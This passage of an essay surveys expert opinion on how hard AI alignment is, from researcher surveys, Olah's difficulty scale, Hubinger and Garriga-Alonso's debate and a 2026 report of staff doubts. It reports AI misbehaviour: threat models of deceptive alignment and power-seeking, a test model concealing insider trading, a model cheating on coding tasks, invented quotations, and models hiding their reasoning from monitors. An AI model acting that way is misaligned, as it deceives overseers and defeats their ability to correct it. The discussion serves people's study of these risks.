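
Bensinger sent the questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, as well as some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, none of whom named DeepMind as their employer. The median answers were 20 per cent for too little research and 30 per cent for AI that doesn't do what people intended, but individual answers ranged from about 2 to 98 per cent.

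Some people's two answers differed widely. One person gave 20 per cent for too little research and 90 per cent for unintended behaviour, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 26 and 66 per cent, partly because even if somebody solved alignment, a company might apply the solution badly or not at all. Their high estimates of disaster largely reflected how they expected companies and governments to behave.

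Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 per cent to a claim much like the one in his first question. In his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did so (58 per cent). He thought that the field had probably changed since 2017 and that his prediction had also been too confident. Bensinger was a well-connected member of MIRI, and he still overestimated how pessimistic his colleagues were, which is a reason to distrust casual statements about what "the field" believes.

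More direct evidence about progress came in 2024, when Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. On the whole, they did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its research covered the range of plausible approaches well. This is a judgement about pace, and it could reflect a hard problem, a small field or a short deadline.

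The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* provides the most recent large set of estimates, from 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent and their mean was 34, with a range from 5 to 95. This is close to Bensinger's result of five years earlier, though the questions and respondents differ. In an August 2020 survey of 75 safety and governance researchers, the median estimate for any existential catastrophe due to AI was only 10 per cent. Starting the comparison with that survey instead of Bensinger's would show a steep rise.

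More surprisingly, the summit's attendees leaned slightly towards spending less of the community's resources on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. They wanted much more spent on stopping people from using AI to seize power. Only 15 per cent put technical safety research among the fields that most needed extra resources, well behind policy and advocacy. They may have thought that alignment was going well, or only that other problems were more neglected. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, so the overall lean towards spending less came almost entirely from those who expected it later.

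One critic said the organisers had invited people from a single intellectual cluster, which represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and had then given them widely read memos about the danger of humans seizing power. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had pushed those memos to the top. Another commenter said a survey of this kind should include leading critics of the consensus from groups such as MIRI, academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

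### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a graph for discussing difficulty separately from doom. It has five levels of difficulty along the bottom: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. A person's view is a curve showing how likely they think each level is. At the steam-engine level, people make a machine safe by trying things and fixing what breaks. Apollo stands for an enormous, organised engineering effort. P versus NP is an open problem in computer science, which asks whether a computer can quickly find every answer that it can quickly check. Extra staff may not help with such a problem if nobody has the right idea.

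*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to put numbers on these labels. Its author asked chatbots for rough estimates of the work involved:

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

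Beyond Apollo, the scale measures how hard it is to solve a problem by adding money and people. It does not simply measure labour, since P versus NP ranks above steam-engine safety but has taken less work.

The essay's author guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done. If the work so far amounts to 10,000 person-years, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000, which is a few times as much as steam-engine safety and a small fraction of Apollo. The percentage is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody can know what share of a problem they have solved until they know what the solution requires. The author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of how language models have turned out, but still thinks the field is very likely not on track to finish in time. *How difficult is AI alignment?* uses a different scale and reports no consensus on where the problem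 falls on it.

### Whether the hard part has arrived

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, used Olah's scale in November 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he agreed that current models were mostly well aligned, and said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would. He thought that if developers only had to train away faults they could easily detect, alignment would be no harder than the steam engine. But he thought it could easily be as hard as Apollo, because the reasons for expecting difficulty had not yet been tested.

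One of those reasons is that people will have to supervise systems more intelligent than themselves. So far, developers can still read what a model did and judge it. The other reason is that a model may behave well wherever people can check, but for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly elsewhere. Hubinger had named three ways this might happen in early 2024, with the probability that each would be catastrophic:

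| How a model might become misaligned | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Hardly seen yet, and still his greatest worry |

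The good news therefore concerns the threat he had always considered the smallest. The midpoints of his 2024 ranges would give a 37 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe if the three threats were independent. Lowering only the first threat's probability to 3 per cent reduces that chance to 34 per cent.

Hubinger expects bad personas to become harder to detect. A model trained on human writing can imitate many characters, including the scheming computers of fiction and its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would act. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training doesn't favour that character. As models improve, it becomes the more successful of the two, and if it is misaligned, it will hide this much better than a character who openly blackmails people.

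The threat from long tasks resembles Omohundro's old argument about instrumental convergence. A company that trained an AI to run a business profitably for years would in effect reward it for seeking money, influence and its own survival. Such an AI might develop its own goal and pretend to share its developers' goal so that they would not change it. Further training would then reward the pretence without changing the goal. Hubinger said nobody had yet done enough of this kind of training to find out whether this would happen.

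Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had worked at two safety organisations, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. According to the classic arguments, greatly increasing reinforcement learning should have produced alien goals. He argued that developers had done this and the models had instead got better at doing what developers intended. He thought the models learned what good behaviour was from human text, and that modest training then pushed them firmly towards it. He also thought an aligned model could help supervise its successor, which could in turn help supervise the next.

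One of Garriga-Alonso's examples was a test in which a model playing a stock trader bought shares on inside information and concealed it. He thought the model had reasonably inferred that its bosses wanted this. The behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it.

Readers replied with cases in which clear instructions had not been enough. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when it was told to say if a task could not be done. Another reader showed ChatGPT repeatedly inventing quotations from a document it could not read. Garriga-Alonso considered this a problem of reliability more than dishonesty, but said it changed his mind a bit. He later said his claim about insider trading was naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

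The two men disagree less about present models than about what those models' behaviour predicts. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He expects developers to have many chances to fail and learn, because progress has been smooth and he expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger would reply that developers can learn only from failures they recognise.

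Other people became more optimistic at about the same time. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Moving between the midpoints of those ranges, from 45 per cent to 6.5 per cent, requires evidence about twelve times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. His reasons included finding current models more aligned than he had anticipated. This is strong evidence that not everyone who studies the problem grows more worried, though it is one person's estimate.

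Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was also encouraged, since developers can improve their safeguards with each new model. But he told Transformer that they were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet, and that being solvable did not mean the problem was solved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thought methods for supervising stronger systems had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into them than he had hoped. He has written that international coordination and serious investment could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent, so on his view much of the remaining danger depends on how much effort people make.

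### Staff doubts in November 2026

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that rapid advances in reasoning had made the strongest models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

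OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what proportion of the staff agrees with them. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But these sources have seen systems that outsiders have not, and none of the surveys can offer that kind of evidence.

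The previous winter, Garriga-Alonso had been reassured that models wrote out their reasoning honestly and were not yet clever enough to hide a scheme in it. But Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning, or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, developers have begun to lose one of their main ways of recognising failures, even before the models surpass humans in nearly every field. Some of the insiders still think the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely.
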